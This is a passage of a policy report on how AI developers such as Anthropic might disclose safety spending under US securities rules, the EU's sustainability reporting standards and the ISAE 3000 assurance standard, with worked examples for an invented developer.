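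There is reasonable evidence that the auditor's work on controls makes accounts more reliable. The SEC cites a study by its own staff that found "strong evidence" of this. It also cites other research in which companies with both reports were less likely to publish materially misstated accounts. The work is also expensive. In a 2009 SEC survey, financial executives thought the control rules had benefits but that the costs were greater. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that the burden was proportionately heavier for smaller companies, which is a reason to exempt a small company but not one with Anthropic's revenue.

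### The SEC's proposals for lighter reporting

In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting every newly listed US company, whatever its size, from the requirement that its auditor report on internal controls for about five years. Under the proposal, described in the fact sheet *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), a company would be a large accelerated filer only if it had a public float of at least $2 billion in two consecutive years and at least 60 months of reporting. All other companies would be non-accelerated filers, which are exempt from the requirement.

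The CFA Institute's *Investors Should Be Watching More Than Just the SEC’s Proposal* (2026) notes that the exemption would also cover companies that have already listed. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, would have been listed for 60 full months at the end of November 2031 and could first become a large accelerated filer at the end of that year. Its auditor would then have to report on its controls early in 2032 instead of early in 2028.

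Non-accelerated filers could also leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports, describe their business in less detail and discuss two years of results instead of three. Losing the risk factors would matter most to anyone following AI safety, because Anthropic put most of the warnings about its models in that part of its prospectus. Readers would also have one less year of spending to compare.

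The SEC argues that lighter duties will persuade more companies to list, giving investors more information than if those companies had stayed private. It also notes that the companies still subject to the full rules hold about 93.5% of the market's public float. But that percentage comes from 2024 data, as the CFA Institute observes, so it leaves out SpaceX and Anthropic. The SEC's figures imply that the five-year rule would remove only about 90 companies from the top category, but that group would now include two of the most important AI developers.

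Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects that the proposal no longer ties lighter duties to a company being small or new, the original reasons for granting them. Under current law, new companies lose most of these concessions once their yearly revenue reaches $1.235 billion. Anthropic's revenue was nearly 14 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Georgiev's objection is convincing for a company of this size, which can easily afford to meet the full duties and whose accounts affect many investors.

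A second proposal would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The form would require the same types of disclosure as a quarterly report (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). If a developer reported a safety cost in its segment note, investors would see it twice a year instead of four times. At its recent rate of growth, Anthropic's compute spending would double between reports.

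*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investor groups told the SEC half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs. Four accounting professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated its harms. In November 2026, half-yearly reporting and the new filer categories were both still proposals. The SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) records that staff met outside groups about the filer categories as late as 9 November. Companies could decline the lighter rules, so investors could press Anthropic to keep reporting in full.

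### Publishing a safety figure outside the accounts

A listed developer can publish a safety figure in its MD&A, in a results announcement or on its website. A figure in the MD&A should follow the SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), which covers performance metrics such as customer numbers. The company must first check whether other disclosure rules already govern the metric, as WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) explains.

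The table applies the SEC's guidance on performance metrics to a figure for safety spending as a share of research. It relies on the summaries of the guidance in KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) and Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Issues Guidance for Key Performance Metrics in MD&A*.

| What the company should explain | What this would mean for a safety share |
|---|---|
| Definition | Which work counts as safety, and whether "research" means research expense or research compute |
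| Calculation, including estimates and assumptions | How the company divides joint costs, and how often its sorting software makes mistakes |
| Why investors would find it useful | For example, that business customers will not buy models they distrust |
| How management uses it | Whether executives set budgets or hire staff on the basis of the figure |
| Any change of method | What changed and why, with earlier figures recalculated where appropriate |

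A developer might find it awkward to explain how management uses the figure. Writing that the chief executive checks the safety share every month when dividing the research budget would be evidence that the segment expense rule applies, but investors would wonder why the developer was publishing the figure if it wrote that no executive uses it.

Recalculating earlier figures can reverse an apparent trend. The invented developer spends $500 million of its $5 billion research expense on safety, or 10%. Suppose that the next year its research expense grows to $6 billion and its safety research to $540 million, or 9%. It then starts counting work on making models more reliable as safety research, which adds $120 million and brings the reported share to 11%. The share seems to have risen, but if reliability work cost $100 million in the first year, that year's share under the new definition was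 12%, so the share has fallen. Under the guidance, companies should consider recalculating but are not required to. Even so, a company that just printed 10% and 11% side by side would risk misleading investors.

Separate rules cover adjusted financial measures, such as adjusted EBITDA, which a company calculates by adding items to an official accounting figure or leaving items out. The SEC calls these non-GAAP measures. Under Regulation G, a listed company that publishes such a measure anywhere, including in a blog post, must show the closest official figure and reconcile the two. In its SEC filings, it must also make the official figure at least as prominent as the adjusted one.

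Whether these rules would apply depends on how the developer calculates its safety cost. The invented developer's $500 million comes entirely from its research expense, so it is arguably part of an official total. If the developer left out the $70 million of depreciation on its chips and published $430 million, it would probably be using an adjusted measure and would have to show the $70 million. A share of chip-hours, such as Anthropic's 6%, is not a financial measure, so the rules require the least of a developer that reports safety this way.

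### Liability for false statements

The strictest liability applies to the registration statement, including the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under this document can sue if it misstated a material fact or left out something needed to keep it from misleading. They do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable but, unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

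Suppose Anthropic's registration statement had overstated its safety spending and the share price fell to $63 when the truth came out. An investor who paid the offering price of $83 could claim up to $20 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading could claim no more than that, because the law measures the loss from the offering price. That investor would also have to show that the shares came from the offering. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as a general drop in AI shares, had caused the fall.

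After the offering, shareholders mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. It covers any statement that could affect people trading the shares, including statements in annual reports, speeches and blog posts. But shareholders must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. An honest mistake in a safety figure would not be enough. If the company later sells more shares to the public, its recent annual and quarterly reports can become part of the new registration statement, and strict liability then applies to them too.

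Courts often dismiss suits over statements too vague for an investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, whereas "10% of our research spending went on safety last year" is a fact that a court can check. A developer that wants to look careful therefore takes less legal risk by making vague claims than by publishing figures.

The other defence covers forecasts. Since 1995, US law has protected companies from private suits over forward-looking statements if they label them as such and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A listed developer could say it plans to spend 12% of next year's research budget on safety, warn that the plan might change, and fall short with little risk of a successful suit. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so the same statement would have been riskier in Anthropic's prospectus. It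 also does not cover statements about past spending. Because the protection depends on warnings, companies would have a reason to keep publishing risk factors even if the SEC made them optional.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The SEC's case against Boeing is a useful precedent because it concerned statements about safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and both crashes involved a flight control function called MCAS. According to *Boeing to Pay $200 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022), Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew after the first crash that MCAS posed a continuing safety problem, but told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". After the second crash, they gave assurances about how the aircraft was certified as safe, despite having contrary information.

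The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had negligently violated the fraud laws. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings (American Machinist, *SEC Fines Boeing, Ex-CEO Over 737 MAX Statements*, 2022). The SEC can bring some fraud charges for negligence alone, so it can act in cases that shareholders would lose under Rule 10b-5.

The SEC treated the statement about the aircraft as misleading because Boeing had specific information that contradicted it, though a court might dismiss such a boast as puffery. An AI developer that called its model the safest on the market while its own tests showed a serious unsolved problem would be in a similar position. The precedent is limited because Boeing settled, so no judge ruled on the puffery defence, and the penalty was only about 0.3% of Boeing's revenue that year. Investigators also had two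 crashes to work from. Without an accident or a whistleblower, the SEC would have little reason to look at a developer's internal records.

### AI washing

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much a company uses AI or how well its AI works. Regulators have made clear that such claims can be material misstatements, according to Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu*.

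The SEC announced its first two cases over false claims about AI in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely claiming to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold drive-through ordering software. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for human order-takers, although people were still helping with most orders. It paid no penalty, partly because its finances were weak. A few months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were entering by hand.

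All four cases depended on a simple fact, that the AI did not do what the company claimed. A false safety figure could be equally simple to prove if a developer reported $500 million but had recorded only $250 million. It would be much harder to prove if the developer had recorded $500 million but reached that total only by counting half of every training run as safety spending. The developer could reply that this was its honest judgement, and a published definition would support that reply, so the definition protects the company as well as its readers.

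No prominent securities suit appears to have depended on how much an AI developer spends on safety. The specialised developers were all private until 2026, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about two weeks by early December. The closest comparison is a suit by Tesla shareholders over claims about the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in 2024, partly because some of the statements were about future plans.

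### The SEC's debate on AI disclosure

The SEC could reduce the uncertainty by telling companies what to disclose about AI. On 4 December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise it, voted to recommend guidance of this kind. The committee thought inconsistent disclosures made companies hard to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of AI inside the business and in consumer products. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) quotes a draft that would have fitted this guidance into existing disclosure rules, including those on the business description and the MD&A.

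SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the recommendation the same day, saying that companies already have to report such information if it is material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). According to The D&O Diary (2025), it was unlikely to lead to rules or guidance but was useful as a model of good practice.

Atkins's reply is reasonable for a company that only uses AI, since the effects should show up in its costs and sales. It is weaker for safety spending, because companies can disagree in good faith about whether the amount is material and none has an example to follow. The committee's plan would not have solved this problem either, because it was about how AI affects a company. A developer could have described its board's oversight at length without saying how much it spent on safety.

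### More reliable figures or fewer of them

Liability could make safety figures more reliable, as Dean and Larsen expect, or it could lead companies to publish less. Most research on the question concerns profits and sales, but it gives some support to both predictions.

The evidence on internal controls supports the first prediction, but only for accounts that companies have to publish. Voluntary disclosure seems to respond differently. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies published more forecasts after the 1995 law reduced their liability.

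Research on new listings also suggests that companies with valuable secrets dislike disclosure. In a 2015 study that the SEC cites in support of its proposal, Dambra, Field and Gustafson estimated that a 2012 law reducing the duties of smaller new companies led to 21 more listings a year. The increase was largest among companies that had the most to lose from disclosure, such as drug developers. AI developers may well dislike disclosing their research budgets for the same reason.

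Shareholders have less legal recourse when a company stays silent than when it publishes a misleading number. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders can sue under the main part of Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. If a listed developer stopped publishing its safety share, shareholders would therefore have little to sue over, but they might have a case if it published the share and hid a change of definition.

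A listing is likely to improve safety figures that the segment rules already require and to discourage voluntary ones. The discouragement need not be strong, because a company with good records and a clear definition takes little risk in publishing an accurate number. Anthropic published its 6% estimate two months before its shares began trading. Its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, will be the first under the new rules in which it could give investors a second estimate.

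## The EU sustainability reporting rules

US securities law protects investors, so a listed AI developer usually doesn't have to report harm to other people if that harm will never cost the company money. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) covers that harm too. It requires large companies to report each year on how they affect people and the environment, what they are doing to address the harm and, where the sums are significant, how much they spend doing so. AI safety is not one of its listed topics, but the CSRD comes closer than US securities rules or accounting standards to requiring companies to report safety spending as a separate item.

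Companies that report under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) publish a sustainability statement in their management report. EFRAG, an association that advises the European Commission on reporting, drafts the standards, and the Commission adopts them as law. The first standards date from 2023. In 2026 the EU cut the number of companies that must report and the amount they must disclose, through a set of amendments called the Omnibus.

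### Double materiality

The general standard, EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), sets two tests for whether a topic is material. A topic is financially material if it could affect the company's results, cash flows or access to finance. It is material for its impact if the company affects people or the environment seriously enough. A topic needs to pass only one test, so a harm can be material "exclusively from an impact perspective".

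Suppose a developer offers a free chatbot to 20 million Europeans, and in one year it gives 10,000 of them dangerous advice about their medicines. Some fall ill but never connect the illness with the chatbot, so nobody sues and no customers leave. The harm costs the developer nothing, so it is not financially material. Under the impact test, the developer must still consider how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Any one of these factors can make a harm severe.

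The company weighs both the severity and the likelihood of harm that has not happened yet, but severity takes precedence if human rights are at stake. So a developer that thinks its model has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone kill a large number of people could not dismiss that harm merely because it is unlikely. Anthropic would find it especially hard to argue that the subject was immaterial, because it warned investors about AI catastrophes in its prospectus.

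In its assessment, a company may take account of precautions already in place if it can reasonably assume they work. A developer that trusted its misuse filters could therefore conclude that the remaining danger was too small to report, and leave out the cost of the filters too. EFRAG partly closes this gap by requiring companies to allow for the fact that readers may need to know how a company manages a harm, even when it manages it well. A company also cannot present the prevention of its own harm as a positive impact on society.

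### From a harm to an amount

A developer first has to decide which standard covers a harm. The most obvious candidate is EFRAG's *ESRS S4* (2026), on consumers and end-users. It covers privacy, discrimination, personal safety and the protection of children, so dangerous medical advice belongs there. But it excludes misuse and unlawful use of a product by its users, such as a criminal writing malware with a model, although developers do a lot of safety work to prevent this.

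The criminal's victims might come under ESRS S3, the standard on affected communities, whose topics include effects on people's security and civil rights. Neither standard fits a model that escapes its developer's control. If the standards omit a material harm or cover it in too little detail, the company must write its own disclosure about it. A developer that took its own warnings seriously would probably need one disclosure for misuse and another for loss of control.

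Next, the developer describes the key actions it took against each harm during the year, those it plans, and what it expects them to achieve. Actions that are part of normal business count, including routine testing before a release. A company with no actions on a material topic must disclose that. For harm to consumers, the developer must also explain how it tracks whether its actions work and how it handles conflicts between those actions and business pressures such as sales. A developer that had postponed a launch to finish its tests would have good reason to describe the decision here, though it would not have to estimate the lost sales.

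As the last step, EFRAG's *ESRS 2* (2026) requires the company to "disclose the amount of significant financial resources allocated to the key actions" during the year. The company must also identify the line items or notes in its accounts that include this amount, and give an indicative range for future spending. The amount includes both capital and operating expenditure, so a developer could not reduce the reported cost of a new misuse filter by capitalising it.

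Under the general standard, a company normally has to show the previous year's amount beside the current one, explain the difference if it has significantly revised the earlier amount, and disclose the judgements that most affect the information it reports. It must correct material errors by restating past figures where practicable.

The amounts a company reports depend on which harms it considers material. The table illustrates this with the invented developer from earlier sections, which has $750 million of safety costs. The first column of amounts applies if the developer reports only harm to its own users, and the second applies if it also reports misuse and loss of control.

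| Key action | Line in the accounts | Harm to users only | All three harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, including experiments | Research and development | $40m | $400m |
| Testing before release | Research and development | $30m | $100m |
| Filters on customer traffic | Cost of revenue | $80m | $200m |
| Total | | $150m | $700m |

Both totals could be accurate, although one is nearly five times the other. Neither total includes the $50 million for governance staff, because the developer might reasonably decide that writing policies and dealing with regulators are not key actions.

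The developer may also report staff as a number of full-time employees instead of a sum of money. If it did this for its safety researchers, whose pay comes to $150 million, the larger total would fall to $550 million. The standards have no rule for dividing joint costs, though the developer would have to explain any division that greatly changed its total.

### How the 2026 standards changed the duty

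EFRAG's *Questions & Answers* (2024) includes the full text of the original duty in its answer to a question about what "resources allocated" meant. EFRAG replied that companies must state amounts when an action plan requires significant spending, but need not name the departments in charge. The 2026 version keeps the central requirement but relaxes much of the surrounding detail.

| Part of the duty | 2023 standards | 2026 standards |
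|---|---|---|
| This year's spending | State the amount and explain how it relates to the accounts | State the amount and identify the line items or notes that include it |
| Future spending | State the amount | Give an indicative range |
| Staff and other resources | Describe the type | May be given as quantities, such as full-time staff |
| Limits on what is covered | None specified | The company may cover only approved and announced actions, and its planned sources of funding |

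EFRAG's *Log of Amendments* (2025) gives the reasons for the changes and prints the old and new wording side by side. Companies had complained that future spending was hard to estimate, so EFRAG replaced the amount with a range. It let companies report staff numbers so that they would not have to convert people's time into money. After companies asked for simpler disclosures in a public consultation, it limited the disclosure to announced actions.

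The changes do little to weaken reporting of the past year's spending, which is the part an outsider can check against the accounts. Identifying the exact line items may even make that check easier. The limit to announced actions is more worrying, because a developer could leave out the cost of a large safety programme by not announcing it, or announce only the programmes whose cost it was happy to publish. Neither version sets a threshold for "significant", so a developer could also argue that a given programme was too small to report.

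### Who must report, and when

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the final Omnibus text on 24 February 2026. EU companies now have to report only if they have both more than €450 million in yearly turnover and more than 1,000 employees. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), the directive took effect on 18 March, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write these changes into national law.

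The test for a parent company outside the EU has no minimum number of employees. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026), the group must have more than €450 million of turnover within the EU and a subsidiary or branch there with more than €200 million. Reed Smith's *EU approves Omnibus I* notes that the group must pass the €450 million test in successive years.

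EU companies new to the regime first report on the 2027 financial year, and non-EU parent companies on 2028, according to *Omnibus I update* (Goldberg, 2026). Their first statements will therefore appear in 2028 and 2029.

The simplified standards became final later in the year, after the Commission adopted them on 3 July and neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected before the scrutiny period ended on 4 September, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September, as Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026) reports. Companies must use them from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026.

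Large companies that already report can leave out the standards on consumers and affected communities for financial years before 2027. Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* points out that they must still disclose whether they found those topics material and, if so, briefly describe their policies, actions and targets. They do not have to disclose how much they spent, so the statements for 2024 to 2026 may contain few figures for spending on preventing harm to users, even from companies that consider such harm material.

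Non-EU groups will have separate standards, which the Commission has said it will not adopt before October 2027, according to RegTech Analyst's *EU delays CSRD sustainability rules for non-EU firms*. That could leave companies less than three months to prepare before the first financial year they have to report on. It is not yet certain that these standards will include the duty to state amounts, which matters here because the largest AI developers are nearly all American.

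### Applying the thresholds to AI developers

The main developers' published totals don't show how much each one sells within the EU, but the thresholds are low compared with their revenue. At recent exchange rates, €450 million is about half a billion dollars.

| Developer | Test that applies | What its figures suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-EU parent | The threshold is about 0.1% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, so it almost certainly passes |
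| Anthropic | Non-EU parent | EU customers would need to supply about 1.5% of its $33.3 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it very probably passes |
| OpenAI | Non-EU parent | EU customers would have needed to supply about 4% of its $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025, so it probably passes |
| Mistral | EU company | It needs more than 1,000 employees as well as the turnover, and its figures for 2027 will decide |

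The rules apply to OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company also has a subsidiary or branch that meets the €200 million revenue threshold. Both probably do, because they contract with European customers through Irish subsidiaries, but this depends on how much revenue those subsidiaries record.

A large EU subsidiary of a foreign group may also have to report separately as an EU company, a year earlier than its parent. Google's main Irish subsidiary probably exceeds both limits, but its own statement would contain little about the cost of AI safety because Google DeepMind does most of its research elsewhere.

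The employee test could exempt Mistral, the Paris-based developer, even if its revenue is high, because AI companies can earn a lot with few staff. A European developer with €2 billion of turnover and 900 employees would be exempt, while a supermarket chain with €500 million and 3,000 employees would have to report. Although the number of staff is a reasonable guide to how much of a burden reporting places on a company, it is a poor measure of the harm its models could do.

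### Limited assurance

Companies must have their sustainability statements independently checked. The EU originally planned to begin with limited assurance, in which the practitioner reports only whether anything suggests the statement is wrong, and later move to reasonable assurance, the level of a financial audit. The Omnibus dropped the move to reasonable assurance, as Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* explains. The Commission must adopt a standard for limited assurance by 1 July 2027, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026).

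Limited assurance is still more than a US auditor gives a safety figure in the MD&A. The link to line items should also help, because the practitioner can start from accounts that an auditor has already examined. But limited assurance is weakest at checking how shared costs are divided between safety and other purposes, which is where a safety figure most needs checking. A practitioner can confirm fairly quickly that a developer paid $100 million for testing, but finding out whether half of a training run was for safety takes detailed work that limited assurance usually leaves out.

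### What SAP reports about AI

SAP, the German business software company, is a useful early case because it sells AI products and has reported under the European standards since 2024. It was not yet required to, because Germany had not written the directive into national law. According to its page *CSRD (Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive)*, SAP assesses its topics for materiality every year. A single impact, risk or opportunity is enough to make a whole topic material, and the latest reassessment added no topics.

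SAP includes "safeguarding ethical AI use" in its sustainability strategy, along with data protection and privacy. The third version of its detailed policy on the subject took effect in June (SAP, 2026). This is the start of the disclosure a developer would need, because SAP has recognised a possible harm and adopted a policy to deal with it. But SAP's page doesn't include the amount spent on this work. That figure would belong in the sustainability statement itself, next to the actions it funded, and SAP would have to report it only if the spending was significant.

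European software companies may have little AI safety spending to report. SAP's business software raises questions about privacy and discrimination more often than about catastrophe, and staff who also build the products do much of the work of answering them. A company that puts another developer's model into its own products has to consider the harm those products cause, but it reports only its own spending. The developer that trained the underlying model bears the cost of making it safe, so even a complete set of statements from Europe's software companies would be a poor substitute for one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

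### The ISSB's narrower test

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes the main alternative to the European standards. It belongs to the IFRS Foundation, like the board that writes international accounting rules. Its general standard, IFRS S1, covers sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect a company's prospects, such as its cash flows or cost of borrowing. IFRS S1 therefore uses only the financial half of the EU's double materiality test.

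The chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would probably not appear in a report under IFRS S1 as long as nobody sued. If a regulator opened an investigation, the same harm could immediately become reportable, because the developer might have to pay a fine or withdraw the product. The developer would describe the possible fine and might mention its safeguards as a way of avoiding one.

The ISSB's approach lets investors in different countries use one set of rules, and it does not require companies to compare unlike harms, such as lost privacy and lost lives. For the EU's standards, EFRAG followed IFRS S1 in allowing companies to leave out figures for the financial effects of a risk if they cannot identify those effects separately or if the estimates would be too uncertain to be useful.

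Those exemptions do not apply to the duty to state spending on key actions. A developer could use them to avoid estimating what a scandal over its chatbot might cost, but not to withhold what it had spent on preventing one. The distinction is sensible because the developer has records of its past spending but can only guess at the cost of a future scandal.

### Cost, secrecy and boilerplate

Companies complained most about the cost of the first reports. Before proposing the simplified standards, EFRAG compared companies' statements for 2024, interviewed companies and analysed the questions they had sent in. It then cut the number of compulsory items by 61%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or about 34%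 of their reporting costs. This implies that they would otherwise have spent about €11 billion over the five years.

These large sums cover the whole regime, from greenhouse gases to late payment of suppliers. A safety figure would add very little to the cost for a developer that already sorts its computing jobs by purpose, as Anthropic did for its 6% estimate. EFRAG put a number on the savings but described the benefits to readers mostly in words, because they are hard to measure. That makes it easy to undervalue information that is useful mainly to the public.

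The EU rules deal better than the US rules with the objection that disclosure helps competitors. A company may leave out information that would seriously damage its commercial position, but only in exceptional cases. It must first decide that it cannot publish the information in a safer form, such as a total, and it must disclose that it has used the exemption. It may not justify the omission by arguing that rivals outside the EU do not have to publish the same information. A separate exemption for trade secrets could protect the details of a safety technique. A single yearly total for safety spending would be hard to withhold under either exemption.

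Vague, standardised text is another common complaint about sustainability reports. EFRAG now tells companies to avoid "boilerplate" when explaining how they assessed materiality and when describing their actions. The new warnings suggest that the first reports had this problem, although they do not show how common it was. The duty to state amounts is a partial remedy, because a developer that copies a competitor's paragraph about responsible AI must still report its own spending.

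### The company's own judgement

The most serious weakness is that the company decides what is material. Unless the answer is unclear, it may judge a whole topic by its strategy, industry and location, without assessing each possible harm. It does not always have to support that judgment with numbers. The Commission widened this discretion in the final text, partly to save companies unnecessary work.

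A company that decides climate change is immaterial must explain why. No such duty applies to AI, so a developer could leave out the risk of losing control of its AI without giving a reason. The Omnibus also removed plans for industry-specific standards, as Mondaq notes. A standard for software companies might have listed the harms AI developers must consider.

The 2026 standards also forbid companies to report most information that they judge immaterial, whereas EFRAG's draft made reporting it optional. The change is meant to keep reports short, but a developer reluctant to disclose a safety figure could say that the figure is immaterial and therefore cannot be reported. However, a company may still include immaterial information to meet a particular reader's needs if it labels the information clearly. An investor or a charity could ask for the figure on that basis, but the developer could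 refuse.

This discretion has some limits. A company must describe how it assessed materiality, including its assumptions and any thresholds, and update the assessment when circumstances change significantly. Its assurance provider could also compare the assessment with the company's other publications, such as a prospectus.

A less extreme choice would be harder to challenge. A developer could treat privacy and child protection as material, report the $150 million it spent on them, and decide that misuse and loss of control were too speculative to include. The figure would be correct and match the accounts, but readers could easily mistake it for the developer's total safety spending, which would be five times as large.

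## Independent assurance under ISAE 3000 and the audits of large online platforms

An independent check of that $150 million would do little for readers, because the practitioner would compare the figure with the developer's own choice of harms, find that it matched and report no error.

The main international standard for such checks is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards that most countries outside the United States follow. ISAE 3000 covers statements outside a company's past accounts, so it is an obvious way to make a voluntary safety figure more reliable. Auditors have already used it to check how the largest online platforms meet their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, a subject at least as awkward to audit as AI safety.

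### Parties, subject matter and criteria

An assurance engagement involves at least three parties. The responsible party, here an AI developer, is in charge of the safety work being examined. The practitioner, usually an audit firm, tests a statement about that work. The intended users, such as investors or a regulator, rely on the result. The developer would normally also write the statement, choose the practitioner and pay the fee.

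ISAE 3000 distinguishes an activity from the statement about it. If a developer states that "we spent $750 million on safety in 2027", the safety work is the underlying subject matter and the statement is the subject matter information. Criteria are the definitions and measurement rules used to get from the work to the figure. A misstatement is a difference between what the developer published and what it would have published if it had applied the criteria properly. Without criteria, therefore, a practitioner cannot judge whether a figure is right.

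Before accepting the work, the practitioner must decide whether the criteria have five qualities. For each quality, the right-hand column gives a definition of safety cost that would lack it.

| Quality | What it means | A definition that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting figure helps users make decisions | Counts money the developer has promised to spend, when users want to know what it spent |
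| Completeness | The figure leaves out nothing likely to affect those decisions | Omits misuse filters without saying so |
| Reliability | Different people who apply the rules get similar results | "All work that makes AI better for the world" |
| Neutrality | The rules do not favour one answer | Counts every doubtful item as safety |
| Understandability | Users can see what the figure means | Lists internal project codes |

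Users must also have access to the criteria, which the developer could publish beside the figure. The developer may write the criteria itself, but if they are unsuitable and it won't change them, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless a law requires it. A practitioner who accepts because of such a law cannot claim to have followed ISAE 3000. A practitioner who discovers after starting that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must qualify the conclusion, reject the statement or decline to give a conclusion.

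These tests rule out the worst definitions but still allow ones that produce very different costs. For the $50 million training run discussed earlier, a practitioner could accept a clear rule that gives a safety cost of $25 million or an equally clear one that gives $5 million.

### Independence, evidence and the report

The practitioner must follow the accountancy profession's code of ethics, including its rules on independence, or requirements at least as demanding. The practitioner's firm needs a system of quality control, and the partner in charge must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Non-accountants may use the standard if they meet equivalent requirements.

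Few accountants could tell whether an experiment on how a model makes plans was safety research or capability research. They would probably hire an AI researcher as an expert, but would remain responsible for the conclusion themselves. They would have to assess the researcher's competence and objectivity, and ask about any interests or relationships that might cause bias. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) adapt these requirements to revised ethics rules on outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Suitable experts may be hard to find, because the people who best understand a developer's research often have worked there, own its shares or hope to be hired.

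The practitioner must weigh evidence that contradicts the statement as well as evidence that supports it. Managers have to say whether they know of any deliberate misstatement, and the practitioner asks them to confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant information. If the developer refused to show its computing logs, the practitioner would have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or resign. If the developer announced the refusal at the outset, and the missing logs would prevent any conclusion, the practitioner could not take the job.

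In the published report, the practitioner identifies the criteria, the level of assurance and the work behind the conclusion. If a problem affects only part of the statement, the practitioner qualifies the conclusion. For example, the practitioner might accept a developer's total "except for" $20 million of security costs that the developer could not document. An adverse conclusion means the errors are too large and widespread for a qualification, and a disclaimer means the practitioner could not get enough evidence to conclude anything.

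### Reasonable and limited assurance for a safety figure

Reasonable assurance requires the practitioner to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows the practitioner to accept more risk and do less work, but the practitioner must warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

The difference is easier to see in the tests a practitioner might run on the invented developer's safety costs.

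| Part of the statement | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' pay, $150m | Ask how the developer drew up its list of safety staff; compare the growth in pay with the growth in staff | Trace a sample of people to contracts and payroll; check project records to see what they worked on |
| Compute for safety experiments, $250m | Ask how the sorting software works; see whether the total moved in a plausible direction | Test the controls over the logs; have an expert classify a sample of jobs; check chip prices against bills |
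| Testing before release, $100m | Compare the total with last year's and with the number of models released | Examine invoices and confirm large fees with the outside testers |
| Division of joint costs | Read the rule and ask whether anyone has changed it | Recalculate the division for the largest training runs |

Both kinds of engagement use comparisons, but those for reasonable assurance are more precise. Suppose the developer has 300 safety researchers who cost an average of $500,000 each, or $150 million in total. If it reported $170 million, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance would investigate the extra $20 million. A practitioner giving limited assurance might only compare trends. If the number of researchers had risen by 20% and their pay by 36%, the developer might explain that it had raised salaries to keep people from leaving. The practitioner could accept this if it fitted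 what they already knew about the company.

The chance of finding errors also depends on sample size. Suppose that 5% of the computing jobs labelled as safety research were something else. A practitioner who examined 10 of the labelled jobs at random would have a 60% chance of finding no mistake. With 60 jobs, that chance would fall below 5%. ISAE 3000 does not fix sample sizes, but it allows a practitioner giving limited assurance to examine fewer items or skip some kinds of test.

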